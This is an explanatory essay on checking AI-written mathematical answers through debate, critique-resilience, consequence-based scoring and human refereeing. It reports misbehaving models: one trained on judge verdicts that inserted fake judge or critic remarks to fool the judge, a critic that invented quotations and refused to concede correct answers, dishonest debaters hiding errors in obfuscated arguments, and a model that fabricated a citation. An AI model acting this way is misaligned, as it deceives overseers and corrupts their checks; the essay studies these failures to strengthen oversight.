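The critic disputes step 2. The proposer defends it with the lemma that every factor of 2ᵖ − 1 has the form 2ᵈ − 1, where d divides p. Since only 1 and p divide a prime p, the only factors of 2ᵖ − 1 would be 1 and the number itself. The critic then offers p = 11 as a counterexample to the lemma, because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89, and neither 23 nor 89 is one less than a power of 2. The judge can confirm this with one multiplication and a list of small powers of 2, even if she could not have found the mistake herself.

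### The theory and its assumption

Irving and colleagues compare debate with complexity classes in computer science. If a judge with limited time hears only one statement, the proposer can convince her of answers to problems in NP, where the evidence for an answer is short and checkable. If a critic may reply, the proposer needs a statement that the judge still accepts whatever the critic says. Each further turn allows harder problems. When the number of turns is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

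Suppose a model in a debate overstates the number of primes below a million. It has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to its total, so at least one of them is too high. The critic picks a half whose count is too high, and the model splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

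*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem debate can settle, the number of places in the transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These results assume *optimal play*, meaning that each model makes the best possible statement, no matter how much computation it takes to find. In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half contains the wrong count. A computer can easily work this out for the numbers below a million, but no computer could do it for all the numbers of up to 300 digits. Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy, and their proposal depends instead on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They say people have to test this claim in each setting.

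### Faults that neither side can locate

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters were evasive and used ambiguous words, and new rules dealt with much of this. One rule let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a word later. But *Debate update* (2020) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano could not fix, the *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

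Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But the honest debater can't reliably say which one, because anyone who could would be able to find the factors by repeating the process, and finding them is far too hard.

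Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike a real proof. They worried more about their physics debates, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater defending a wrong answer picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. After doing this many times, the debater has probably assumed several false claims that support the answer, and an opponent can't easily tell which ones are false.

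Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest critic can object that they too must contain a mistake somewhere. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Otherwise she sees a correct step, as she would in a sound proof.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. This limit removes much of what the PSPACE result seemed to offer. An expert may be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to break the reasons into steps a layperson can check.

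### Two ways around the problem

One reply is to make the proposer write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the honest side can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side's computation is unlimited. The critic can work through the argument and point to a bad step, and a person has to judge only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however long the argument is.

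Debate requires models that can produce a complete chain of reasoning that a careful person could, in principle, check in full. Mathematicians rarely write proofs in that much detail. A model that can do so may also be able to write a formal proof, which would reduce the need for debate.

The other reply lets the critic be uncertain. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a *prover* splits a claim into subclaims and an *estimator* assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can judge one directly. If the prover bets in the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error; otherwise it loses.

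Suppose a proof has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the proof and, without contradiction, give each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the prover bets that 99% is too low for some step, it gains 0.01 with probability 99% and loses 0.99 with probability 1%. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the fault no longer helps.

This protocol needs the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is reasonably small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority support, so ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps fails if any one of them is wrong, so ρ = 100.

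An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug and 1/100,000,000 for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate less exact subclaims.

The prover must also be able to answer all the subclaims in at least one stable version of its argument. If it can't, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but the estimator can still defeat wrong ones on average. The guarantee applies to performance over many questions, so the verdict on a particular open problem could still be wrong.

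### Does debate help a weaker judge?

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because she lacks information or because she lacks ability. Someone assessing a proposed solution to an open problem usually has the whole argument in front of her, so she mainly needs help making up for a lack of ability, but many of the encouraging early results concerned judges who lacked information.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not see, and found that debate made the judge's verdicts more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly because the debaters quoted the passage. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates on mathematics, coding and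 logic questions, with nothing hidden from the judges, and found that debate had smaller and less consistent benefits.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who lacks ability. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the stronger model defended its own answer unopposed. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree. The gains below are in a score that averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the answer for itself.

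| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

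Debate helped in the first three rows, where the false-pass rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the share of correct answers rejected hardly changed. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate had no clear effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A simpler prompt also halved the gain for Qwen3.5-122B, to 7.3 points.

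The critic's first statement produced nearly all the benefit. Removing the later rounds left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. A reviewer with a candidate answer can therefore start with one independent criticism and check it carefully, which takes much less work than a long debate.

Rebuttals may matter more when models train on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and accuracy had begun to fall while the reward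 kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play the critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected an answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The improvement was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This stability would be more valuable on problems without an answer key, where nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

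The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won nearly every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even then, it began to quibble over the wording of problems and rarely conceded that an answer was right, although its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations from the answer, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of this, although a reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge.

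An alternative to debate may suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step and reach a consensus. For one pair of models, the procedure beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger judges. A consensus may be easier to follow than a dispute, but it leaves no opponent to expose a mistake that both models share.

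People and models can also respond differently to the same debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than guessing. It started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one side.

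Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Groups of human judges improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues weighted their votes. Groups of model judges did not improve significantly under any of the voting or discussion rules. When similar models discussed a verdict, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did.

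The debaters had no documents hidden from the judges, but the judges' main disadvantage was still a lack of facts about unfamiliar subjects. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a person could follow a dispute over a difficult proof.

### Answers that stand until someone refutes them

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a substitute for correctness based on criticism. An answer is *critique-resilient* if a particular set of critics with a fixed budget fails to produce an objection that a judge confirms. Each objection must include evidence, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a faulty line of algebra, that the judge can check by reading a small part of the answer.

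A critic can object that the answer is wrong, that the question is badly posed, or that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check. The last objection counts against the answer, so a model can't protect a weak argument by making it vague. Whoever submits the answer has to make it checkable, as with the judge who sends back programs that come without a proof that they stop.

Marro and colleagues tested the idea with eight models. Each model wrote and answered a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and a question stayed in the test only if its author's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The other models then attempted the question, and its author either accepted each answer or raised an objection. The two sides could debate the objection for up to five turns each, and then the remaining models voted on it. If the vote wasn't unanimous, a person with a postgraduate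 degree in mathematics or computer science decided.

This produced 1,819 answers to valid questions. The critics accepted 1,201 and objected to about 620. The models unanimously upheld 566 of the objections and rejected 10, which left 44 for people to decide. The final ranking of the models correlated with their results in three mathematics competitions at 0.82 to 0.85.

Judging a specific objection also seems to require much less ability than solving the problem. When GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models at answering questions, replaced the human adjudicators, it produced almost the same ranking. Another check treated GPT-5.4's judgments as correct and found that it agreed with each model's criticism 88% to 96% of the time, although the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%.

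GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of answers that critics had failed to refute and found that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs (4.2%). If GPT-5.4 read them correctly, at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs is wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. The low rate for the strongest models is encouraging, but two models that make the same mistake will not contradict each other.

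These were also questions that at least one model could apparently answer. One was to find the singular points of a particular curve, a standard exercise. The first stage of the procedure cannot work for an open problem, because nobody has an answer to submit with the question. Critics can still challenge a proposed answer in the second stage, but they may miss more errors when the mathematics is unfamiliar.

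### What a confirmed error refutes

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes trying a simple form of adversarial criticism, using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. Some of the mistakes were theorems that had counterexamples as stated.

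The AI reviewers described earlier did much worse, and most of their mathematical complaints about machine-learning papers were false. But five flags are a small sample. Even if only 55% of such flags were real, all five would be real about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also cannot tell how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

He values the method because he can check a flagged error quickly. Once someone has shown him why a lemma fails for n = 2, he can confirm it in minutes, but he thinks verifying a whole paper could take weeks.

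A confirmed error refutes the argument that depends on it, but the conclusion may still be true. The false lemma about 2ᵖ − 1 invalidates the proof that used it, but doesn't show that there are only finitely many such primes. Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper, one of the five flagged, still seems to hold once the faulty step is corrected. An early version of the main theorem about prover–estimator debate was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found the error and repaired it. Showing that an answer is false requires evidence against the conclusion itself, such as a counterexample to the theorem.

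Surviving criticism is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often the critics find real faults. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed proofs are correct, and a group of critics finds a real error in 90% of the flawed ones. About 9 or 10 flawed proofs will survive along with the 5 correct ones, so a surviving proof has about a 34% chance of being correct. A second group that independently caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise that chance to about 84%, but a group with the same blind spots as the first would leave it unchanged. On an open problem nobody knows the detection rate, so survival shows only that these critics, in the time they had, found no error that anyone could confirm.

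## Testing an answer by what it helps to solve

Besides looking for faults in an answer, a reviewer can find out what follows from it or what it helps people to do. For more than a century, mathematicians did this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody proved until November 2026. They proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis is true. These results were useful and didn't contradict one another, which gave people some reason to believe the hypothesis.

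Son and colleagues call this "support by consequences". In February 2026 they based their own validator on it and named the score *consequence-based utility*.

### How the score works

The reviewer first needs some *neighbourhood questions*, which resemble the open problem but have known answers. She gives a language model, the *solver*, the open problem and one candidate answer, and tells it to refer to them while answering one neighbourhood question. A program compares the solver's final answer with the known one. She repeats this many times for each candidate.

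With K neighbourhood questions and T attempts at each, the score of candidate C is

U(C) = (1/KT) × the sum of v(k, t) over all questions k and attempts t

where v(k, t) is 1 if attempt t at question k reaches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. U(C) is therefore the solver's accuracy with that candidate in view. Son and colleagues expect correct candidates to score higher because they contain a method that carries over to similar questions.

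One of their problems, the one whose answer is 11,504, concerns Coxeter groups, which are groups generated by reflections. Mathematicians label the main finite ones with a letter and a number, such as D₈ and E₇. Each group has an associated algebra with one basis element for every element of the group. The problem is to add up the basis elements for certain elements of D₈, called the *distinguished involutions*, square the sum, and find the total of the coefficients in the result.

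D₈ has more than five million elements, but the calculation is simple because the sum is the algebra's identity element, which behaves like the number 1 in multiplication. Squaring it changes nothing, so the total is the number of distinguished involutions. Mathematicians divide the group into blocks called *left cells*, each of which contains exactly one distinguished involution. D₈ has 11,504 left cells, so the total is 11,504.

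A wrong candidate also gets as far as counting the distinguished involutions, but it then confuses left cells with irreducible representations, another standard set of objects attached to the group, and gives 170 as the answer.

One neighbourhood question is the same problem for E₇. A solver that has read the correct candidate can go straight to counting the left cells of E₇, while one that has read the wrong candidate may count irreducible representations instead. But the second solver may also correct the mistake, in which case the wrong candidate gets credit. Another neighbourhood question is to count the elements of two groups at which a certain function equals 1. The wrong candidate's mistake has no obvious bearing on that count, so this question may not distinguish the two candidates.

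### Two candidates, 64 attempts each

Suppose a reviewer has one neighbourhood question and the solver attempts it 64 times with each of two candidates. It succeeds 40 times with candidate A and 28 times with candidate B, so their scores are 62.5% and 43.8%. The standard error of a score U from n independent attempts is

√(U(1 − U)/n)

which is 6.1 percentage points for A and 6.2 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(6.1² + 6.2²), or 8.7 points, and the gap of 18.8 points is 2.2 times as large. If the two candidates were equally helpful, a gap this big would appear only about 3% of the time. With nine candidates there are 36 pairs to compare, though, and it would not be surprising to find one such gap by luck.

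With only eight attempts per candidate, the standard error of the difference would be about 25 points, so the same two scores would mean very little. But Son and colleagues found that the score from eight attempts was within 5 points of the 64-attempt score on average, probably because the solver nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed with many of the candidates, so luck had little effect on their scores.

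More attempts at the same question can't correct for that question being unrepresentative. B might beat A on another question, and Son and colleagues had at most two questions for each problem. The reviewer should also run the solver without any candidate. If it succeeds 45 times out of 64 by itself, then neither candidate has helped, even though A still ranks above B.

### How it compared with judges and reward models

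The researchers' dataset, ExpertMath, has 192 problems written by experts, including 70 originals and 122 neighbourhood questions. The experts received about $600 for each package of problems and solutions. Five models, two of which could search the web and run code, produced candidate solutions to the originals. Reviewers compared each final answer with the expert's and read the reasoning, then kept four correct candidates and five wrong ones per problem.

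Four open-weight models then acted as judges, reading each candidate and scoring it from 1 to 10, and as solvers, attempting the neighbourhood questions. Both roles used 64 runs and similar amounts of text, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference between them.

| Model | Top pick correct, as judge | Top pick correct, as solver | AUC, as judge | AUC, as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
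| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

All four models ranked candidates better as solvers than as judges on these two measures. On a third, the share of correct candidates placed in the top five, Qwen3-235B did better as a judge, by 80% to 74%. The published results don't include margins of error. With 70 problems, the nine-point rise in GPT-OSS-120B's top-pick accuracy amounts to about six problems, which could be luck. Gains in all four models are less likely to be luck, although the models all worked on the same problems.

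Solver scoring was especially good at keeping wrong answers from scoring above the average for their problem. Only 8% to 14% of them scored that high, compared with 53% when the two Qwen models judged the answers. But fewer correct answers scored above average too. With Qwen3-235B as the solver, 52% of correct model-written answers did, compared with 90% when it was the judge. Ties are probably part of the reason, because if the solver fails no matter which candidate it reads, every candidate scores zero and none is above average.

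Reward models did worse. The best of the four tested had an AUC of 67.9%. The worst, AceMath-72B-RM, had an AUC of 20.8%, which means it systematically ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Its top pick was correct only 8% of the time, compared with 44% for a random pick. Son and colleagues point out that the reward models used much less computing, since the conventional ones scored each candidate only once. Less computing should make scores noisier, which brings the AUC closer to 50%, so it would not explain an AUC of 20.8%. Reversing the model's ranking would have given an AUC of 79.2%, about as good as the best validator in the study, but nobody could have known to do that without an answer key.

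### Where the judge went wrong, and where it won

To find out why the two methods differed, Son and colleagues looked at 112 wrong answers that GPT-OSS-120B rated above average when judging them, but that scored below average when it used them to solve problems. They used GPT-5 Pro to draft labels for the errors, and a doctoral student in mathematics confirmed the labels. Many answers had more than one kind of error.

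In 80 of the answers (71%), the reasoning skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct it. In 77 (69%), it contained a false step or a wrong calculation. In 35 (31%), it used a named result to support an important claim without deriving the result or giving its conditions. One wrong answer from the study, for example, included the false claim that every tree on n labelled points comes from a smaller tree by adding the last point in one of two ways. Both ways give the last point at most two neighbours, so they miss the star-shaped tree in which that point is joined to all the others.

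An answer that skips the hard step can still look convincing to a judge, but it does little to help a solver. This plausibly explains the results, though the 112 answers were all cases where the judge was wrong and the new method was right. The analysis doesn't cover wrong answers that helped the solver, or correct answers that skipped just as many steps.

Judges also tended to undervalue the experts' own solutions, which were often short and informal. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong answer on 49% of problems, compared with 83% for the solver scores.

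The advantage of solver scores over direct judging depends on difficulty. As problems became harder for a model, the scores it gave right and wrong answers as a judge moved closer together, while the solver scores stayed further apart. On easier problems, judging can work better. Son and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 77 competition problems paired with close variants, and its top pick was correct 93.5% of the time as a judge and 85.6% as a solver. Judging also had the higher AUC, 69.1% against 64.0%. The solver could often answer the variants without help from the candidate answers, so they made little difference to its accuracy.

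Neighbourhood questions can also be so hard that the solver always fails. The right difficulty therefore depends on the solver, and someone using today's models would need harder questions than Son and colleagues did.

Expert-written questions are expensive, so the researchers also tried questions derived from earlier papers and questions written by Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-OSS-20B's top pick was correct 79% of the time with the paper-derived questions and 72% with Gemini's, compared with 43% and 45% when it acted as a judge. This evidence is weaker because three models had to agree on the answer to each neighbourhood question and a model judge decided which candidates were correct. A model may also write a question that has no definite answer, and solvers often fail to notice. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 99 problems with contradictions, missing assumptions or no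 unique answer, and the best model identified the flaw only 49% of the time.

### Useful but wrong, correct but useless

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Percy Heawood found a fatal gap in it in 1890, but he also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. A reviewer in 1880 who scored Kempe's proof by how much it helped with the five-colour problem would have given it an excellent score despite the gap.

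A candidate can also help without proving anything. In the Coxeter example, just stating that the answer is the number of left cells would probably help a solver with E₇ about as much as a full proof. Consequence-based utility therefore can't distinguish a proof from a correct guess about the method. A candidate that only summarizes the subject well could also score highly. To test for this, a reviewer could give the solver a few textbook pages instead of the candidate and see whether the solver's accuracy rises just as much.

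Research on training gives more evidence that wrong reasoning can be useful. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted 48,000 pieces of model-written reasoning by whether the final answer was right. Models trained only on reasoning with wrong answers gained most of what other models gained from reasoning with right answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning with wrong final answers can even teach a model better than correct solutions written by people, because it is closer to the way the model writes. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered pieces of reasoning scored 50% on a competition, compared with 43% for one trained on the 421 that reached correct answers, though the unfiltered set was more than twice as large.

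By contrast, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points when half the training examples contained wrong reasoning. All these studies trained models on many examples, whereas consequence-based utility shows a solver one candidate at a time. A wrong final answer can also follow from mostly sound reasoning. The studies therefore don't show how often a wrong candidate will score well, but they give reason to doubt that only correct ones will.

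Some training methods reward usefulness separately from correctness. *OPOD* (2026) compares how likely a teacher model is to give the known answer with and without seeing a student model's reasoning. The student is rewarded whenever its reasoning raises that likelihood, even if its own final answer was wrong.

Correct material can fail to help, or do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) define the usefulness of a worked example as the fall in a model's error rate when the example is in the prompt, which can be negative. In one task, models had to decide whether a film review was positive. "I can't say this film is wonderful" is a correct example of a negative review, but a prompt full of such examples can lead a model to misread straightforward praise. In some tests, models did worse with correct examples of this kind than with no examples. The harm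 was greatest for smaller models and harder tasks.

An answer's usefulness also depends on how well it suits the solver. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) compared four versions of a training set for a small model. The model reached an accuracy of 30% when trained on the version that a reward model scored highest, and 39% when trained on the lowest-scoring version, which had stayed closest to the small model's own solutions. A solver might likewise learn more from a mediocre answer in a familiar style than from an excellent one in an unfamiliar style.

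A correct answer can also be useless to a solver because it is too long or too short. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would probably be far too long to put in the solver's prompt. An expert may settle a problem in two lines by citing a formula that the solver doesn't know how to apply.

### What changes with an open problem

Models had written four correct candidates for every original problem in ExpertMath, so each problem was one that some model could solve. The experts also knew the solutions when they wrote the neighbourhood questions, and Son and colleagues had asked them for variants that become straightforward once someone understands the original. Nobody can follow that instruction for an open problem, because nobody yet knows which idea solves it.

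A reviewer can use solved cases of the same problem instead. Suppose a candidate answer is a general method for constructing Hadamard matrices. She could ask a solver to use it to build one of size 428, which mathematicians first did in 2005, and check the result with a short program. But the solver may reproduce the published construction without using the candidate answer, so she would need to compare the solver's success rates with and without it. Even if the method works for size 428, it may fail for the sizes that are still open.

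Son and colleagues left tests on open problems to future work, and there seem to be no published ones yet. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that when correct answers are rare, a validator should reject as many wrong ones as possible while losing very few correct ones. A reviewer of open problems would want to know how well a validator does this, but Son and colleagues' main figures are AUCs, which don't measure it directly because they average over strict and lenient pass marks alike.

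Their own method first proposes possible errors, then decides whether each is real and serious. On answers to research-level problems, with GPT-OSS-120B and a pass mark that rejected at most 5% of the correct answers, it rejected 58% of the wrong ones, compared with 36% for repeated judging by the same model. If only 1% of candidates were correct, an expert would have to read about 45 accepted answers to find each correct one with the new method, and about 68 with repeated judging. The researchers set the pass marks using known answers and did not compare their method with consequence-based utility.

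### True consequences of false answers

Reviewers can also check what a candidate answer logically implies. As with the bounds on the cosine, a false consequence exposes an error, but an answer with some true consequences can still be wrong. "Every odd number greater than 1 is prime" correctly implies that 3, 5 and 7 are prime, but it also implies that 9 is prime, which is false.

A low score from a solver is weaker evidence against an answer than a false consequence is. The solver may have failed because it misinterpreted a correct answer, so consequence-based utility can neither prove nor refute a candidate.

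A true consequence gives more support when it is surprising. If answer A implies B, and a reviewer learns that B is true, the probability of A becomes

P(A) / P(B)

where both are the probabilities she gave before learning it. Suppose she gave A a 10% chance. If she had given B a 50% chance, A now has a 20% chance. If B had seemed much less likely, at 12.5%, A now has an 80% chance. If she was already certain of B, the probability of A doesn't change.

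Deriving known theorems from a new answer is therefore useful mainly for finding contradictions. Even a long list of correct derivations can be misleading, because an inconsistent theory implies every known theorem and its negation.

In the sciences, the best consequence is a precise prediction that is later confirmed. Even a confirmed prediction can come from a false premise. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld assumed that electrons travel round the nucleus in ellipses, and derived a formula for the small splittings of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula matched the measurements very well. Physicists later abandoned the idea of such orbits, but in 1928 Paul Dirac's theory of the electron led to the same formula from quite different assumptions.

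The Riemann hypothesis had a similar success. In 1975 Gary Miller proved that, if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true, a computer can test whether an integer is prime in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the integer's length. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena proved that such a test exists without assuming the hypothesis. The hypothesis had therefore led to a true and important conclusion, but it was still unproved 24 years later.

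Before Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a theorem that assumed the hypothesis was only as reliable as the hypothesis itself, however many other theorems assumed it too. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the proof within about a day of its release.

### Waiting for other people to use it

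Researchers who build on an answer may test it without meaning to. If they use it to derive something they know to be false, they have found an error. But many uses, such as mentioning a theorem in a paper's introduction, could never expose one. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was accepted for 11 years before its error was found.

Relying only on a theorem's statement doesn't test its proof either. Nie and colleagues used their method to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a mathematician who had used only those conclusions would have had no problems that revealed the mistakes.

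Before people can use an answer, someone has to understand it. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes how a group of mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin, then wrote a shorter, human-checked version of the argument and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The paper argues that easier proof checking won't remove the need for this work, and that the supply of qualified readers limits how quickly it gets done.

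Some correct answers may never find such readers. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-written proof of a problem he had failed to solve when he was younger. He couldn't see the intuition behind it, although it was in his own field. He and a colleague had AI look for faults and test many examples, and it found nothing wrong. He believed the proof was probably correct but decided it would be easiest to prove the result himself. If other people react the same way, a lack of uptake is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

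Publication doesn't guarantee that others will use a result. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) discusses a proof that passed peer review and appeared in a journal but did not gain acceptance.

With the Riemann hypothesis, people could use the theorem before they could apply the method of its proof to other problems. Alpöge's code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, so many results that had assumed it became theorems as soon as the proof passed its checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began writing a guide to the argument with help from several AI models. Two days after the release, the draft had reached 265 pages (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove, so mathematicians could not yet learn the whole method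 from it.

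## Review by human experts

Before a mathematics journal publishes a proof, an editor normally asks one or more *referees*, specialists in the subject, to read it and recommend whether to accept it. Most AI-written answers to open problems also need a specialist to read them. Even when a program has checked every step, someone has to decide whether the proof answers the right question, and only a few people may be able to judge that for a given problem.

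### What a referee does

A referee should know the papers closest to the problem, because many faults in AI-written answers are in the citations. One answer described in Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues' *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) relied on a theorem it attributed to a paper by the mathematician Larry Guth. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented a statement essentially equivalent to the problem and deduced the answer from it.

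Journal referees often check less than outsiders suppose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, which includes a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites interviews with editors of leading journals. These editors first judge a paper's importance, based on quick opinions. Checking its correctness comes later, takes longer and never guarantees that the paper is correct. Whoever arranges the review of an AI-written answer should therefore explicitly ask reviewers to check that it is correct.

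Several referees can divide up a long argument, but someone has to check that the parts fit together and that none is missing. In 1983, mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups. The proof was spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and one case was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

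A referee who can't follow a step asks the author to supply what is missing. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and questions from Nick Katz, who was refereeing it, exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the gap a year later. A model can answer such a question within minutes, but the new step may be no better than the old one, so the referee has to check it too. Checking is easier if the referee asks the model to state the step as a separate lemma with all its conditions, and to give the exact passage from any paper it cites.

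The referee should also record what she did not check. The panel that reviewed Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture was reportedly "99% certain" that it was correct but could not check all the computations, and the journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. For an AI-written answer, a useful record lists the version she read, the lemmas she worked through, the sources she opened and the calculations she repeated.

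### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, the project that produced the false citation of Guth, held its second round in June 2026. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own unpublished research, in fields from computability theory to metric geometry. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers had already tried the problems on several models, with a 30-minute time limit, and none had solved any of them.

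They then tested four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times, from academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus. The organisers ran all four systems themselves, and each had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. The contributors had suggested referees. Two or three referees read each answer, which was labeled with an animal's name instead of the system's. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then settled on one verdict for each answer.

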